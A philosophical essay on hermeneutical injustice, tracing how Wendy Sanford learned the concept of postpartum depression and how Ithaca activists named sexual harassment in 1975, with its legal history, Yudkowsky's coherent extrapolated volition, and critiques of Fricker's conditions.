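# Hermeneutical injustice, consciousness-raising and the supply of missing concepts

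## What does it mean to lack a concept for a harm?

Hermeneutical injustice is the disadvantage people suffer when they cannot understand an important experience, or get others to understand it, because their group has had an unfairly small part in making their society's shared concepts. The term comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who looks back on its origins in *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice* (2017). Women's groups of the late 1960s and the 1970s supplied some of the missing concepts, including that of sexual harassment. A separate body of work, mostly in moral philosophy but partly on artificial intelligence, identifies a person's good with whatever she would want for herself if she knew more. Both subjects bear on whether "knowing more" would include having concepts she now lacks.

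One of Fricker's main examples is Wendy Sanford, who had her first child in 1969 and fell into a depression. Sanford later helped to write the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, and she told her story on a panel of the book's founders, which *Formative Years* (Ditzion, Hawley and colleagues, 2014) reports. She used to sink to the living-room floor and cry while the baby napped. When she told her obstetrician, he patted her hand, told her not to want too much, and recommended an occasional trip to the library. Around the end of 1969, judging by her son's age, an acquaintance got her to an evening course on women's health that laywomen were teaching in a lounge at MIT. In a small group there, Paula Doress-Worters said she had felt drained, worried and afraid for months after her own baby's birth. When Sanford asked what it was, Doress-Worters said it was postpartum depression, a serious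 condition caused by hormonal changes and social isolation, which many doctors dismissed as the "baby blues". Sanford recalled learning that what she had been feeling "had a name" and that "it wasn't my fault".

Sanford has told this story more than once, and the versions differ a little. In The Harvard Crimson's *The Women Themselves*, from 1976, she calls postpartum depression "something I didn't know existed" before she took the course, which the newspaper places at the YWCA. In a later version, from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement and quoted in *Hermeneutical injustice* (Romdenh-Romluc, 2016), Sanford says that her husband had blamed her too, and that in one forty-five-minute period she stopped regarding her state as a "personal deficiency". The panel text is her own reconstruction, more than four decades after the event. The relief from blame appears only in the memoir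 and the panel text, so it is less certain than her not having known the condition existed, which she had already said in 1976.

### Word, concept, fact and interpretation

When we say that Sanford "learned about postpartum depression" that evening, we are describing four changes. She learned a term. She acquired a concept, which is a way of classifying things in thought. She learned some facts, such as that other women in the circle had felt much as she did. And she arrived at an interpretation, which is the claim that a concept applies to a particular experience, in this case her own months of crying on the floor.

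The concept is the hardest of these to pin down, because it does more than group some feelings together. As Romdenh-Romluc explains, "postnatal depression" labels the low mood, the irritability and the sense of being unable to cope, and it also classes them as a known medical condition. Once they are classed that way, it makes sense to think that the woman needs medical help and her family's support, and it no longer makes sense to treat the feelings as her own peculiar failing. Addiction works in the same way. *Epistemic Justice and Psychiatric Clinical Practice*, an article on a psychiatry website, includes a thought experiment about a society that has no medical concept of addiction and can understand it only in moral or religious terms. People there could see the same drinking and ruined households but would draw different conclusions about whom to blame.

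A person can know the facts of her situation and still lack a concept for it. This was roughly Sanford's position in the doctor's office. She knew that she cried, that she was tired, and that she felt as if she were falling apart. She told the doctor nothing false and left out little that she could have noticed, but she could only classify these things as her own inadequacy. She also did not know how many other mothers were going through the same thing, a fact she could have understood in words she already had. Her case therefore illustrates the lack of a concept only in part, because some of her ignorance was factual.

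Having a concept is also different from having a word for it. If Sanford had gone home from MIT remembering everything except the phrase, she could still have grouped her own state with that of Doress-Worters, expected similar causes, and recognized the same thing in a friend. She would only have had trouble looking it up. The reverse case is more troubling, and Romdenh-Romluc discusses an example of it that Fricker also uses. In *A Boy's Own Story*, Edmund White's semi-autobiographical novel about growing up gay in 1950s America, the narrator knows the word "homosexual" and a good deal about his own desires. He wants to love men and be loved by them, but he does not want to be a homosexual, because the only concept that comes with the word is that of a sick and perverted kind of person. He lacks the concept of homosexuality as an ordinary form of human sexuality; knowing the word does not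 help him acquire it, and may well hinder him.

Some people have every concept they need but lack a fact. Fricker (2016) gives an example in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*. British films made after the Second World War left out the black Caribbean and African soldiers who had fought in it, and much of the white public forgot about them. Fricker argues that this forgetting involved no shortage of concepts. A viewer who had the ideas of a soldier, a colony and a war could understand the sentence "Caribbean soldiers fought for Britain", but did not know, or had forgotten, that it was true. Fricker distinguishes this kind of ignorance from the kind she discusses as hermeneutical injustice, where the concepts themselves are in short supply.

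Finally, someone can have the word, the concept and the relevant facts and still not have the interpretation. A woman might understand postpartum depression thoroughly, know exactly how she has felt since the birth, and doubt that her feelings are a case of it. She may think a bad marriage explains them better, and she may be right. Unlike a concept, an interpretation can be true or false of a particular person. In the panel account, Doress-Worters described her own illness and what she was doing about it (exercise, and time with other mothers). Sanford mentions nobody who diagnosed Doress-Worters, who seems to have applied the concept to herself.

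### Who had the concept in 1969?

Sanford lacked the concept of postpartum depression, but other people already had it, since she learned it from Doress-Worters. Goetze (2018) makes this point in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* and credits feminist activists with producing the interpretive tools that Sanford needed.

The panel's recollections suggest an older source for the concept. After her own depression, which followed a birth in 1966, Doress-Worters was frustrated to find no literature on the subject "for lay readers", which implies that some existed for specialists. The women researching the course relied on a few sympathetic doctors for access to medical journals. And the physicians who talked of "baby blues" must have noticed that low mood after childbirth was common enough to name. This suggests that medicine already had a concept of the condition,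 at least in its specialist literature, but that the concept had not reached the woman on the living-room floor. Her obstetrician either did not have it or did not think to apply it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* instead places the example in a time before medicine recognized postpartum depression as a serious condition. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a few specialists could have been writing about it while most doctors, husbands and friends thought of it as a passing mood. But the recollections of a few laywomen are weak evidence for the state of medical knowledge in the 1960s, and they don't show how closely the concept in the journals matched the one Sanford took home. In the version Brownmiller recorded, Sanford describes the cause as partly physiological and partly "a real societal thing, isolation". The group may have found isolation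 named as a cause in the medical literature, or they may have added it from their own experience.

Sanford's case does show that a concept is always missing for someone in particular. Some of the experts had the concept, but Sanford did not. Fricker also gives an example in which the sufferer has the concept and the officials lack it. Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is followed about by a religious fanatic who is trying to convert him. Joe understands very well that this is menacing and that the police ought to deal with it, but the police cannot make sense of his complaint and have, as Fricker puts it, "no appropriate box to tick on their form".

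### Fred and the two boxes

If someone had asked Sanford in the autumn of 1969 what she wanted, she could hardly have answered "treatment for postpartum depression". A helper who went only by her stated wishes would have missed what she most needed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, takes up a general form of this problem and introduces it with a much simpler case.

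Fred wants a diamond that is in either box A or box B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked but, intuitively, hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his "decision". Fred's "volition" is for box B, which he wants all along in the sense that he wants the diamond. To find Fred's volition, we imagine that he knows where the diamond is and ask which box he would pick. This method, extrapolation, works out what a person would want under improved conditions. It doesn't by itself settle what the friend should do. He could tell Fred, open the boxes in front of him, give him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn from it.

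Yudkowsky's interest in Fred came from a worry about AI. He thought people might one day build an AI powerful enough to remake the world, and he did not trust its programmers, or anyone else, to write a short list of moral principles for it to follow. He proposed instead that the AI should extrapolate what human beings want and act on that. He defines the result, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and, as the fourth condition, "had grown up farther together".

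He illustrates each clause, mostly with further episodes from the life of Fred:

- "Knew more" means correcting what people are wrong or ignorant about, as with the diamond.
- "Thought faster" means giving them more time and more brainpower, so that someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see, and prefer, a simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" means counting people's wishes about their own character, so that a Fred who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, would get no help with the killing.
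- "Had grown up farther together" means extrapolating people in one another's company, because that is where much of their growth takes place, and not as if each had sat alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky also required that the AI act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree, and that it extrapolate them in a way people would wish for. He presented the proposal as work in progress and said that he might drop it within a year or so. The name has lasted, and according to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on a discussion forum, people now often use it for what an idealized version of a single person would want, with no AI involved. This later use is the one relevant to Sanford.

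Like Fred in the diamond case, Sanford was ignorant of something, went wrong because of it, and would have wanted something different had she known. But before anyone opens the boxes, Fred can already say "the diamond is in box B". He understands the sentence and knows what would make it true, but he thinks it is false. Learning the truth moves his belief from one possibility to another that he could already consider. Before the meeting, Sanford could not have said "I have postpartum depression", wondered whether she had it, or asked her doctor to rule it out. The closest she came was to ask Doress-Worters "What was it?", without any particular answers in mind.

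Yudkowsky was aware of wider gaps than the one about the diamond. In a second version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and somebody wants his opinion on how to design one. Yudkowsky writes that this Fred would have to "answer moral questions he doesn't know how to ask". He also uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Yet the only example he gives to explain "knew more" is the box.

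"Knew more" may or may not cover both kinds of ignorance. On a narrow reading, the person learns the answers to questions she could already have asked, but gains no new concepts. On a wide reading, she also gains concepts that let her ask new questions. The two readings could differ on what she would want. If the extrapolated Sanford learns only that many new mothers cry on the floor while the baby sleeps, she might conclude that many women are bad at motherhood, whereas on the wide reading she can also ask whether they are ill. Even if "knew more" covers only facts, a procedure might supply her concept through the fourth clause, "had grown up farther together", which her evening at MIT resembles at least as much.

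## How did sexual harassment get its name?

Wendy Sanford learned a concept that some specialists already had. Carmita Wood, Fricker's other main example, left her job in 1974 because of conduct that had no agreed name, and the women who took up her case settled on "sexual harassment" in spring 1975. Philosophers mostly know her story from a few pages of Susan Brownmiller's 1999 memoir, *In Our Time*. Several surviving documents from 1975 agree with the memoir on the main events, but they give reason to doubt that Wood had as much trouble describing what happened to her as Brownmiller suggests.

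### Wood's claim for unemployment benefits

In 1966 Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, and five years later she became its first female administrative assistant. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, uses the memoir and a later history by Fred Strebeigh to reconstruct what happened next. The promotion brought Wood into regular contact with a distinguished professor, who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand in his pocket. She developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer to another department, did not get one, and resigned. Some of these details come from Lin Farley, whom Brownmiller quotes, and not from Wood.

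Wood then applied to New York State for unemployment benefits. People who had left a job voluntarily qualified only if they had a good reason. When the claims investigator asked why she had left, Wood was "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes", Brownmiller writes in a passage reprinted in BroadAgenda's *Listening to those who've been let down by language* (2023). Pressed to fill the blank on the form, she answered that her reasons were personal. The state refused her claim and, according to Clanchy, refused it again on appeal.

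In 1975 Wood went for help to the women's section of Cornell's Human Affairs Program, which ran courses that included work in the surrounding community. Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, taught a course there on women and work, and had brought in two friends, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné. Baker (2005) recounts in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that the subject had already come up in Farley's class the previous autumn. Farley could find little to assign on women's working lives, so she had the class talk about their own, and she concluded that every one of them had at some time quit or lost a job because of men's behavior. Sauvigné recalled that all the women who heard Wood's story had been through something similar, and none had ever told anyone.

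### Choosing the phrase

The group decided to hold a speak-out, a public meeting where women would testify about their own experience. They needed a name for the subject in their publicity. Blakemore reports in a History.com article that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before they settled on "sexual harassment". Farley later explained that everyone had to "be talking about the same thing".

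The phrase took a few weeks to win out. Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975) announced the speak-out and a new organization, Working Women United, on 3 April in a press release, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*. They used "sexual exploitation" three times, counting the heading, and "sexual harassment" once. Baker calls the release one of the earliest printed uses of "sexual harassment", so there may be earlier ones. Two days after the release, the Ithaca Journal ran a story headlined "Women Fight 'Intimidation'", according to Baker's notes. A month later, Wood herself was still alternating between "harassment" and "intimidation". A second group, founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, named itself the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion.

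The rejected words would have covered less conduct. Coercion and intimidation both suggest a threat, but a man can harass a woman through small repeated acts without threatening her. Lawyers were also already using the term "racial harassment" for conduct at work, and that usage later mattered in the courts.

The speak-out took place on 4 May 1975. According to Baker, 275 women came and about twenty testified. The speakers included waitresses, a mailroom clerk, a factory shop steward and an assistant professor. Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), the transcript of the event, shows that they applied the phrase very widely. Several described bosses who groped them or punished them for saying no. But Susan Madar applied the phrase to employers who passed her over because they did not find her attractive. Mary Shelley, a secretary who had given talks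 on gay liberation, applied it to her fear that she could not make a career in a department that knew she was a lesbian. Wood's daughter, Angela Faust, applied it to a man who would not make her a business partner while she was his girlfriend.

These uses fit the definition the organizers had in mind, which was the treatment of women workers as sexual objects. Courts never made all such treatment unlawful, so the phrase from Ithaca entered the law with a much narrower meaning.

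Some people also picked up the term without grasping the concept, or at least without accepting it. Denise Rush, the shop steward, told the meeting that on the day her factory was leafleted, the men started yelling "That's sexual harassment!" whenever anybody did anything, and laughing hysterically. One of them slammed the leaflet down on her desk.

### What the Ithaca survey could show

At the end of the afternoon the organizers handed out a questionnaire. Farley had just testified before New York City's Commission on Human Rights, and its head, Eleanor Holmes Norton, was interested in the issue but needed data. Deirdre Silverman, a social scientist at Ithaca College, had helped write the questionnaire and had testified at the speak-out. She reported in *Sexual Harassment* (1976) that 70 per cent of the respondents had experienced sexual harassment at work at least once, and 91 per cent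 thought it a serious problem for working women.

Silverman's respondents were 100 women who had attended the speak-out and 50 food-service workers at the state university in Binghamton. Other accounts differ slightly from hers. Nemy's New York Times story of August 1975, *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, gave the issue its first national coverage. Nemy reported 185 respondents and described those in Binghamton as members of a civil service union who were unfamiliar with the issue. Blakemore puts the share harassed at over 75 per cent.

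Whichever count is right, 70 per cent is not an estimate of the share of American women harassed by men at work. Women who came out in the rain for a meeting on the subject were more likely than others to have been harassed themselves. If Silverman's count is correct, only about 36 per cent of them returned the form. Respondents filled it in after hours of testimony, during which Wood and another speaker had mentioned a figure of six women in ten. The organizers' definition of harassment was also broad.

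The Binghamton group is the more useful part of the sample, but Silverman did not report it separately. Seventy per cent of 150 is 105 women. If all 100 attenders had been harassed, only 5 of the 50 food-service workers need have been, but a total of 105 is also consistent with all 50. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the published total about women who had not sought the issue out.

More modestly, the survey shows that Wood's experience was not peculiar to her, and that women in very different jobs reported the same general kind of treatment. This was news to many of the women in the room. The survey also has some value as a record of what happened to those who objected. Silverman reports that a third of the women who complained officially were penalized for it, but only about a dozen women, 12 per cent of those harassed, had complained officially. The organizers made much stronger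 claims in public, which the survey could not establish. Nemy quotes Farley as calling harassment at work "literally epidemic", and Silverman wrote that its frequency suggested that virtually all men were actual or potential harassers. The organizers were more careful in Working Women United's newsletter item *Issue Draws National Support*, where they called the questionnaire a starting point for broader statistics.

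### What the concept let a claimant argue

Wood's dispute was over state unemployment insurance, but a federal law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, came to matter more. It forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex. By late March 1975, Sauvigné was arguing that it ought to cover cases like Wood's. She did not know that women elsewhere had already sued on that basis, and she wrote to women lawyers to find out whether anyone had.

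Baker counts six federal district courts that issued opinions on such claims between August 1974 and November 1976. Five ruled against the women. The judges held that a supervisor's advances were a personal matter, unrelated to the woman's sex or employment. Two women in Tucson, Arizona, brought one of the losing cases. At the speak-out, Wood spoke hopefully of two women in Arizona who had taken their boss to court, but said nobody knew how it would work out. She may have meant the Tucson case, which the judge had already dismissed in March.

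The earliest of the six opinions concerned Paulette Barnes, who worked for a federal agency in Washington and said she had lost her job for refusing to sleep with her supervisor. The judge understood her account, but held that if the agency had discriminated against her, it had done so because she refused an affair and not because she was a woman. Barnes could tell the court what had happened without a new concept, but she needed the court to class it as discrimination. She was arguing for that nine months before the speak-out, without the Ithaca phrase.

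*Williams v. Saxbe*, decided in April 1976, was the first success. Diane Williams had also refused her supervisor at a federal agency in Washington. Judge Charles Richey accepted that a boss who punishes women for turning him down creates an obstacle for one sex and not the other. A woman in her position could now cite the ruling to argue that her dismissal was sex discrimination. Editorial writers around the country mocked the ruling.

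The federal appeals court in Washington gave the argument much more weight in July 1977, when it reversed the ruling against Barnes in *Barnes v. Costle*. Judge Spottswood Robinson, who had been a leader in the civil rights movement, reasoned that the supervisor would not have made his demand of a man, so Barnes's sex was a cause of what she lost. More than seventy courts have since cited the decision. One odd consequence of the reasoning, which the court noted, is that a bisexual supervisor who made the same demand of men and women would not be discriminating. The reasoning also covered only a woman who had refused and lost some tangible part of her job as a result, so someone who put up with daily groping and kept her post and salary had no claim under it.

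Catharine MacKinnon's *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979) addressed both difficulties. She distinguished "quid pro quo" harassment, in which a superior trades job benefits for sex, from harassment as a condition of work, which a woman has to endure to keep her job. She argued that harassment is discriminatory because it keeps women in an inferior position at work, whether or not a particular man would have treated a male employee differently. This gave claimants who had lost no pay or promotion a worked-out argument that the treatment was itself the injury.

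Baker's main purpose is to correct the common belief that MacKinnon invented the legal claim. Williams and Barnes had won before MacKinnon's book came out. MacKinnon was one of the few people who answered Sauvigné's letters in 1975, and Baker finds a similar theory of male dominance in a 1976 master's thesis by Lynn Wehrli of the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion. Baker also traces the idea of harassment as a working condition to women in mining and construction, whose male co-workers were often trying to drive them out rather than have sex with them. In one Kentucky case from 1977, men at a coal company had stripped a miner named Frieda Myers and covered her in grease. The case involved no offer of a promotion in return for sex. The same year, the Department of Labor required federal construction contractors to keep their sites free of "harassment, intimidation, and coercion".

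In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, issued guidelines on sexual harassment (Baker dates their adoption to 1981). They covered both sexual demands backed by a threat to the job and unwelcome sexual conduct that made a workplace intimidating, hostile or offensive. The guidelines did not bind the courts, but claimants could now cite a government definition, and employers could read it before anyone sued.

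In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986) the Supreme Court accepted both kinds. Mechelle Vinson said that her supervisor at the bank had pressed her into sex many times over several years. She had been promoted on merit throughout, so she could not show that she had lost any promotions, but the Court held that she did not have to. It also held that the question was whether she had welcomed his advances, not whether she had gone along with them voluntarily. This second point matters for anyone who gave in because she needed the job. Farley had made much the same point when she opened the speak-out eleven years earlier, telling the audience that many women had no real option to refuse and that a woman's cooperation did not show that there was no problem.

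### What women could already say

In the standard story, women could neither understand sexual harassment nor explain it to others before feminists coined the phrase. The part about Wood's claim form relies heavily on Brownmiller, who wrote about twenty-four years after the events.

Farley and colleagues put it differently in their press release. They wrote that the state had ruled that sexual harassment, and the painful physical effects of prolonged anxiety, were not good cause for leaving a job. They also wrote that it was the Unemployment Service that had called Wood's reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". If this is accurate, at some stage the officials knew what she was complaining about and decided that it was not good cause for leaving.

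The two versions can be reconciled. Wood may have written "personal" on the form and said more on appeal, and the officials may have borrowed her word. The press release was a campaign document, so "sexual harassment" was presumably the campaigners' term rather than the state's, but the people who wrote it were working with Wood at the time. Clanchy regards it as relatively uncontroversial that Wood could not make her experience intelligible to the official, but that seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from the memoir alone.

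Wood may also have stayed silent because she was "ashamed and embarrassed", as Brownmiller writes in her own account. People often can't bring themselves to tell an official something they understand quite well. Clanchy cites several critics who find it hard to believe that Wood didn't understand her own experience, given that she took her complaint to a group of feminists.

Other women at the speak-out had complained without using the phrase, and their employers had understood them. Lou Edelman worked in a company mailroom, where her boss put his hands on her as he squeezed past. She once drew a line around herself and told him that everything inside it was hers. When she described his behaviour to a man in the personnel office, the man said it was very serious, but about a week later he warned her that she would be sued for slander or libel if she told anyone. Similarly, of the women in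 the survey who had not complained through official channels, 42 per cent told Silverman and her colleagues that complaining would have achieved nothing, and a third feared the consequences for themselves.

But some speakers had lacked an adequate concept for their experiences, as well as power. Kate Harps, a secretary whose boss had turned on her after she stopped dating him, had blamed her own inability to cope with him. She said she was only now beginning to feel that the fault lay with the men and "the way it's set up". Connie Korbel had thought of such episodes as a game she knew how to play, and told herself that you can't blame a guy for trying. She could describe each incident, but only as flirtation or one man's bad manners.

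Wood left little direct evidence of what she had thought before she met Farley. At the speak-out she said she could not talk about her own case, but she described her first job as a waitress, at sixteen, when her boss took her downstairs on the pretext of showing her the wine cellar. She was terrified, and she kept it from her parents because she needed the job and thought her father would kill the man. So she had known since her teens that such treatment was wrong and dangerous. She said she had not known how common it was ("I thought I was alone"), which is ignorance of a fact. In the press release she also compared the pinching and leering to poor lighting and bad ventilation, treating them as workplace faults that an employer ought to fix. This may have been a new idea to her, or she may have thought so all along and found in Ithaca the first people who would print it.

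Women protested sexual harassment long before it had that name. The legal historian Reva Siegel begins her short history of it with enslaved women and domestic servants, whose masters and employers could force sex on them with little fear of the law. *Alliance Against Sexual Coercion*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that women carried knives to protect themselves from foremen, and that a strike got the foremen fired. It cites the autobiography of Mary Anderson, the first director of the federal Women's Bureau. The entry is a weak source for the details, but women who strike over their foremen's conduct have evidently recognized a shared grievance.

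Baker argues that Black women's knowledge of racial discrimination helped them recognize sexual demands at work as discrimination too, and that they thought of using existing precedents on racial harassment. Three of the six plaintiffs in the early Title VII cases (Barnes, Williams and Margaret Miller) were Black. Six cases are too few to prove Baker's argument, but Barnes and Williams both worked for agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and Barnes and Miller first filed complaints of race as well as sex discrimination. Vinson was also Black, and Clanchy describes Wood as Black, though Baker does not mention her race. BroadAgenda reports a related criticism by the philosopher Nora Berenstain that African American women had their own resources for talking about sexual harassment, which white feminists long ignored.

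On this evidence, the women of 1975 already had several partial concepts for what was happening to them, rather than none. The most useful was discrimination, which some women were using in lawsuits that judges were still rejecting. The phrase "sexual harassment" gave women a common label for incidents that each had classified differently, and the lawsuits gradually gave that label legal consequences.

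### Coercive control

Coercive control reached the law by a different route. It is a pattern of behaviour in which one partner dominates the other by cutting her off from friends, watching her movements and controlling her money, with or without physical violence. Researchers and advocates for battered women developed the idea over several decades, and the best-known account of it is the American sociologist Evan Stark's book *Coercive Control* (2007). Women's Aid and other British charities then campaigned for a new offence. In 2015 Parliament made controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship a crime in England and Wales.

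Victims also contributed to this concept, since researchers and advocates built it largely from what women in shelters and support groups told them. But a woman living with a controlling man was more likely to learn the finished concept from a professional than to help make it, so she resembles Sanford more than the women in Ithaca. She also has a smaller part in applying it under criminal law. Barnes and Williams had to decide for themselves that they had suffered discrimination before they could sue, whereas the police and prosecutors decide whether a case fits the concept of coercive control. They must show that the behaviour had a serious effect on the victim, such as making her fear violence on at least two occasions, but she need not call it coercive control herself.

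## When is a missing concept an injustice?

People often lack useful concepts, and usually nobody has wronged them. If Carmita Wood lacked one when the state refused her unemployment benefits, we still need to explain why that was an injustice and not only a misfortune. In *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, Fricker (2006) argued that unequal power can prejudice a society's understanding of social experience, so that some groups suffer a distinctive kind of injustice. Most of the later debate is about the version of this argument in her 2007 book, *Epistemic Injustice*.

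### Fricker's conditions

A case has to meet several conditions, which Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, separates more sharply than Fricker does. First, a person must have a serious interest in making something about herself intelligible, to someone else or to herself. As Romdenh-Romluc notes, a minor annoyance that nobody understands would not count. Wood clearly had such an interest, because her income depended on the claims investigator understanding why she had left her job.

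A gap in the hermeneutical resources must also hinder her. Describing the gap as a missing word suits Wood's case better than Fricker's other examples. Joe, whom a religious fanatic pursues in *Enduring Love*, has a word for what is happening and tells the police that the man is "harassing" him. Clanchy therefore takes a gap to mean having only ill-fitting concepts, and borrows the philosopher Rachel Fraser's account of fit. A concept fits a speaker's purpose if her hearer will draw the conclusions she needs from it, and won't draw conclusions that hurt her. The investigator was unlikely to conclude from "the professor made me feel uncomfortable" that Wood had suffered a serious wrong and deserved her benefits. He might have concluded this if she had said "the professor sexually harassed me". The officer who takes Joe's call thinks that harassment involves injury, damage or threats, so when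 Joe reports none of these, the officer concludes that there is no harassment. When Joe says that the man wants to convert him, the officer starts talking about religious freedom.

A missing concept is an injustice only if it leaves someone worse off than others who also lack it. In Fricker's account, Wood and her professor both lacked the concept of sexual harassment. Fricker does not count the professor as a victim, because he lost nothing he cared about and was free to carry on, while Wood lost her job.

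Finally, hermeneutical marginalization must have caused the gap. A group is marginalized in this sense when others exclude its members from the activities in which a society makes and spreads its concepts, or keep them in a subordinate position there, even though taking part would be of value to them. Fricker mentions journalism, politics, academia and law. People who choose to stay out are not marginalized. Marginalization may affect only part of someone's life. Fricker imagines a well-paid woman in a macho corporation who can make sense of other parts of her job but cannot frame the need for family-friendly working conditions, even to herself, because in that company it could only signal a lack of commitment.

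Fricker adds two claims about motive to explain the gap in Wood's case. People try hardest to understand what it serves them to understand, and it did not serve men to understand their treatment of women at work as harassment. Since men dominated the relevant professions, the people best placed to spread the concept had no reason to spread it. Clanchy slightly corrects the first claim, since people who are mistaken about their interests will try to understand what they *think* it serves them to understand. Fricker's explanation still holds with this correction, and it fits the history in Ithaca fairly well. Lin Farley had some experience of two of the professions on Fricker's list, journalism and academia.

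In 2017 Fricker and the philosopher Katharine Jenkins restated the definition. In their version, which Clanchy quotes, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she tries and fails to make a significant social experience intelligible "to oneself and/or to others," and hermeneutical marginalization is a significant cause of the failure. This makes clear that someone who understands her own experience perfectly can still be a victim. The failure can also have other causes, as long as marginalization is a significant one.

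### Harm, injustice and bad luck

Fricker distinguishes the primary harm of hermeneutical injustice from the secondary harms that follow from it. The primary harm is that the person cannot make intelligible something she has a particular interest in making intelligible. Wood's loss of benefits and the added stress were secondary harms. If an official had paid her claim without understanding it, she would have kept her benefits but still suffered the primary harm.

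Goetze points out that Fricker is inconsistent about what the primary harm is. Sometimes she describes it as a failure to know one's own experience, which Sanford suffered, and sometimes as a failure to convey it, which is Joe's only problem. Choosing either one would exclude some of her main examples. Goetze suggests treating both as forms of a single harm, in which an important experience is unintelligible at some crucial moment.

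A missing concept can do harm without being an injustice. Fricker contrasts her examples with the case of someone whose illness medicine does not yet understand. Doctors can't diagnose it, friends may not believe in it, and the missing concept may harm him as much as Sanford's harmed her. Fricker calls this bad luck, because unequal power did not produce the gap. She holds that an injustice must be wrongful as well as harmful, "whether because discriminatory or because otherwise unfair", and that marginalization makes the harm wrongful in cases like Sanford's.

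Her verdict therefore depends on why nobody understands the illness. Suppose researchers had neglected it because nearly all the patients were women, and women had little say in what medicine studied. The symptoms would be the same, but the patients would now have a grievance. Similarly, if a few specialists understood postpartum depression in 1969, whether Sanford suffered an injustice depends on why their knowledge had not reached her or her obstetrician. One plausible reason is that doctors did not take women's complaints seriously, and Doress-Worters's remark about the "baby blues" supports this. Medical knowledge also tends to spread slowly, which probably explains part of the delay. Under the 2017 definition, Sanford can still be a victim if both causes contributed, provided that the first was significant.

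### Must the victim's own group be marginalized?

Fricker thinks so, and most philosophers who have taken a view agree with her. But she also counts Joe as a victim, and he is a straight, white, educated man and a successful science journalist. She says this is because his partner and the police marginalize him on this one subject by trivializing what he tells them. She calls his case "incidental", meaning a one-off and not part of a general pattern of social power, and Wood's "systematic".

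Romdenh-Romluc objects that this conflates cause and effect. Joe's marginalization was supposed to explain why he could not make himself understood, but as Fricker describes it, the marginalization consists in that same inability. Clanchy adds that the order of events is wrong, because the officer trivializes Joe's complaint only towards the end of the call, after the misunderstanding.

Clanchy proposes dropping the membership condition. The marginalization of some group must still have caused the gap, but the victim need not belong to that group. In Joe's case, Clanchy argues, the group is women. Most victims of stalking are women, but it was mainly men who shaped the concept. The first known use of the word in print for anything other than hunting animals was in The Washington Post in 1976, about the serial killer known as Son of Sam. Film reviewers then applied it to the killers in horror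 films. In 1990 California passed the first American law against stalking, after a fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, but the legislators did not try to investigate the wider problem. A policeman who had picked up the concept from such sources might well infer that a man who isn't famous, and whose pursuer shows no sign of wanting to kill him, is not being stalked. If women had had more say, the concept might have fitted both their experience and Joe's better.

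This story is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Joe is a character in an English novel, but the films and laws are mostly American. Clanchy cites a British inquiry that found the police concentrated on celebrities, but it reported in 2012, long after the novel came out.

Clanchy also gives an example that does not depend on the history of stalking. Smith, an imaginary man working at a New England university in the early 1970s, resigns because his boss is sexually harassing him. He is refused unemployment benefits because, as in Wood's case, the investigator has no concept that would make sense of what he says. It would be odd to hold that Wood suffered an injustice while Smith merely had bad luck. Romdenh-Romluc has similar worries about real men who are victims of rape or domestic violence and cannot get others to understand because of common ideas about masculinity. Clanchy's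 view is that such men can be victims of hermeneutical injustice, and it uses "incidental" for cases like theirs, where the damage is collateral.

Without the membership condition, Fricker's only remaining reason for denying that Wood's professor was a victim is that he had no interest in understanding what he was doing. The philosopher Laura Beeby had suggested that he might have been both a harasser and a victim of hermeneutical injustice. Clanchy thinks this is possible because, on an Aristotelian view, nobody can flourish without being morally good, and a man who can't see that he is seriously wronging someone is far from good. Whether we agree depends on what we count as a person's interests. The professor had an interest in learning the truth about himself if his interests included becoming a better man, but not if they were limited to what he cared about at the time.

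Even then, the argument works only if the professor was ignorant, and Clanchy doubts that he was. The testimony from Ithaca gives reason for doubt. The man in personnel who told Lou Edelman that her boss's behaviour was very serious could see that it was wrong, presumably without needing the phrase "sexual harassment".

### Badger-baiters and the English Defence League

Fricker's account may be too wide as well as too narrow. Romdenh-Romluc asks us to consider British men who bait badgers or set dogs to fight. They regard these as traditional pastimes that hold their communities together, whereas the public regards them as barbaric. The men come mostly from the white working class, which has little access to law, journalism or politics. The public's view harms them, since they have to meet in secret and risk fines and prison. They seem to meet all of Fricker's conditions, yet hardly anyone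 would call them victims of injustice on this account. (Fox-hunters have made much the same complaint, but they tend to be wealthy, so Fricker's account excludes them.)

Romdenh-Romluc makes the same argument about the English Defence League (EDL), an anti-Islamic street movement founded in 2009. Its members described it as a human rights organization but could not persuade the public that it was one. They too came largely from the white working class.

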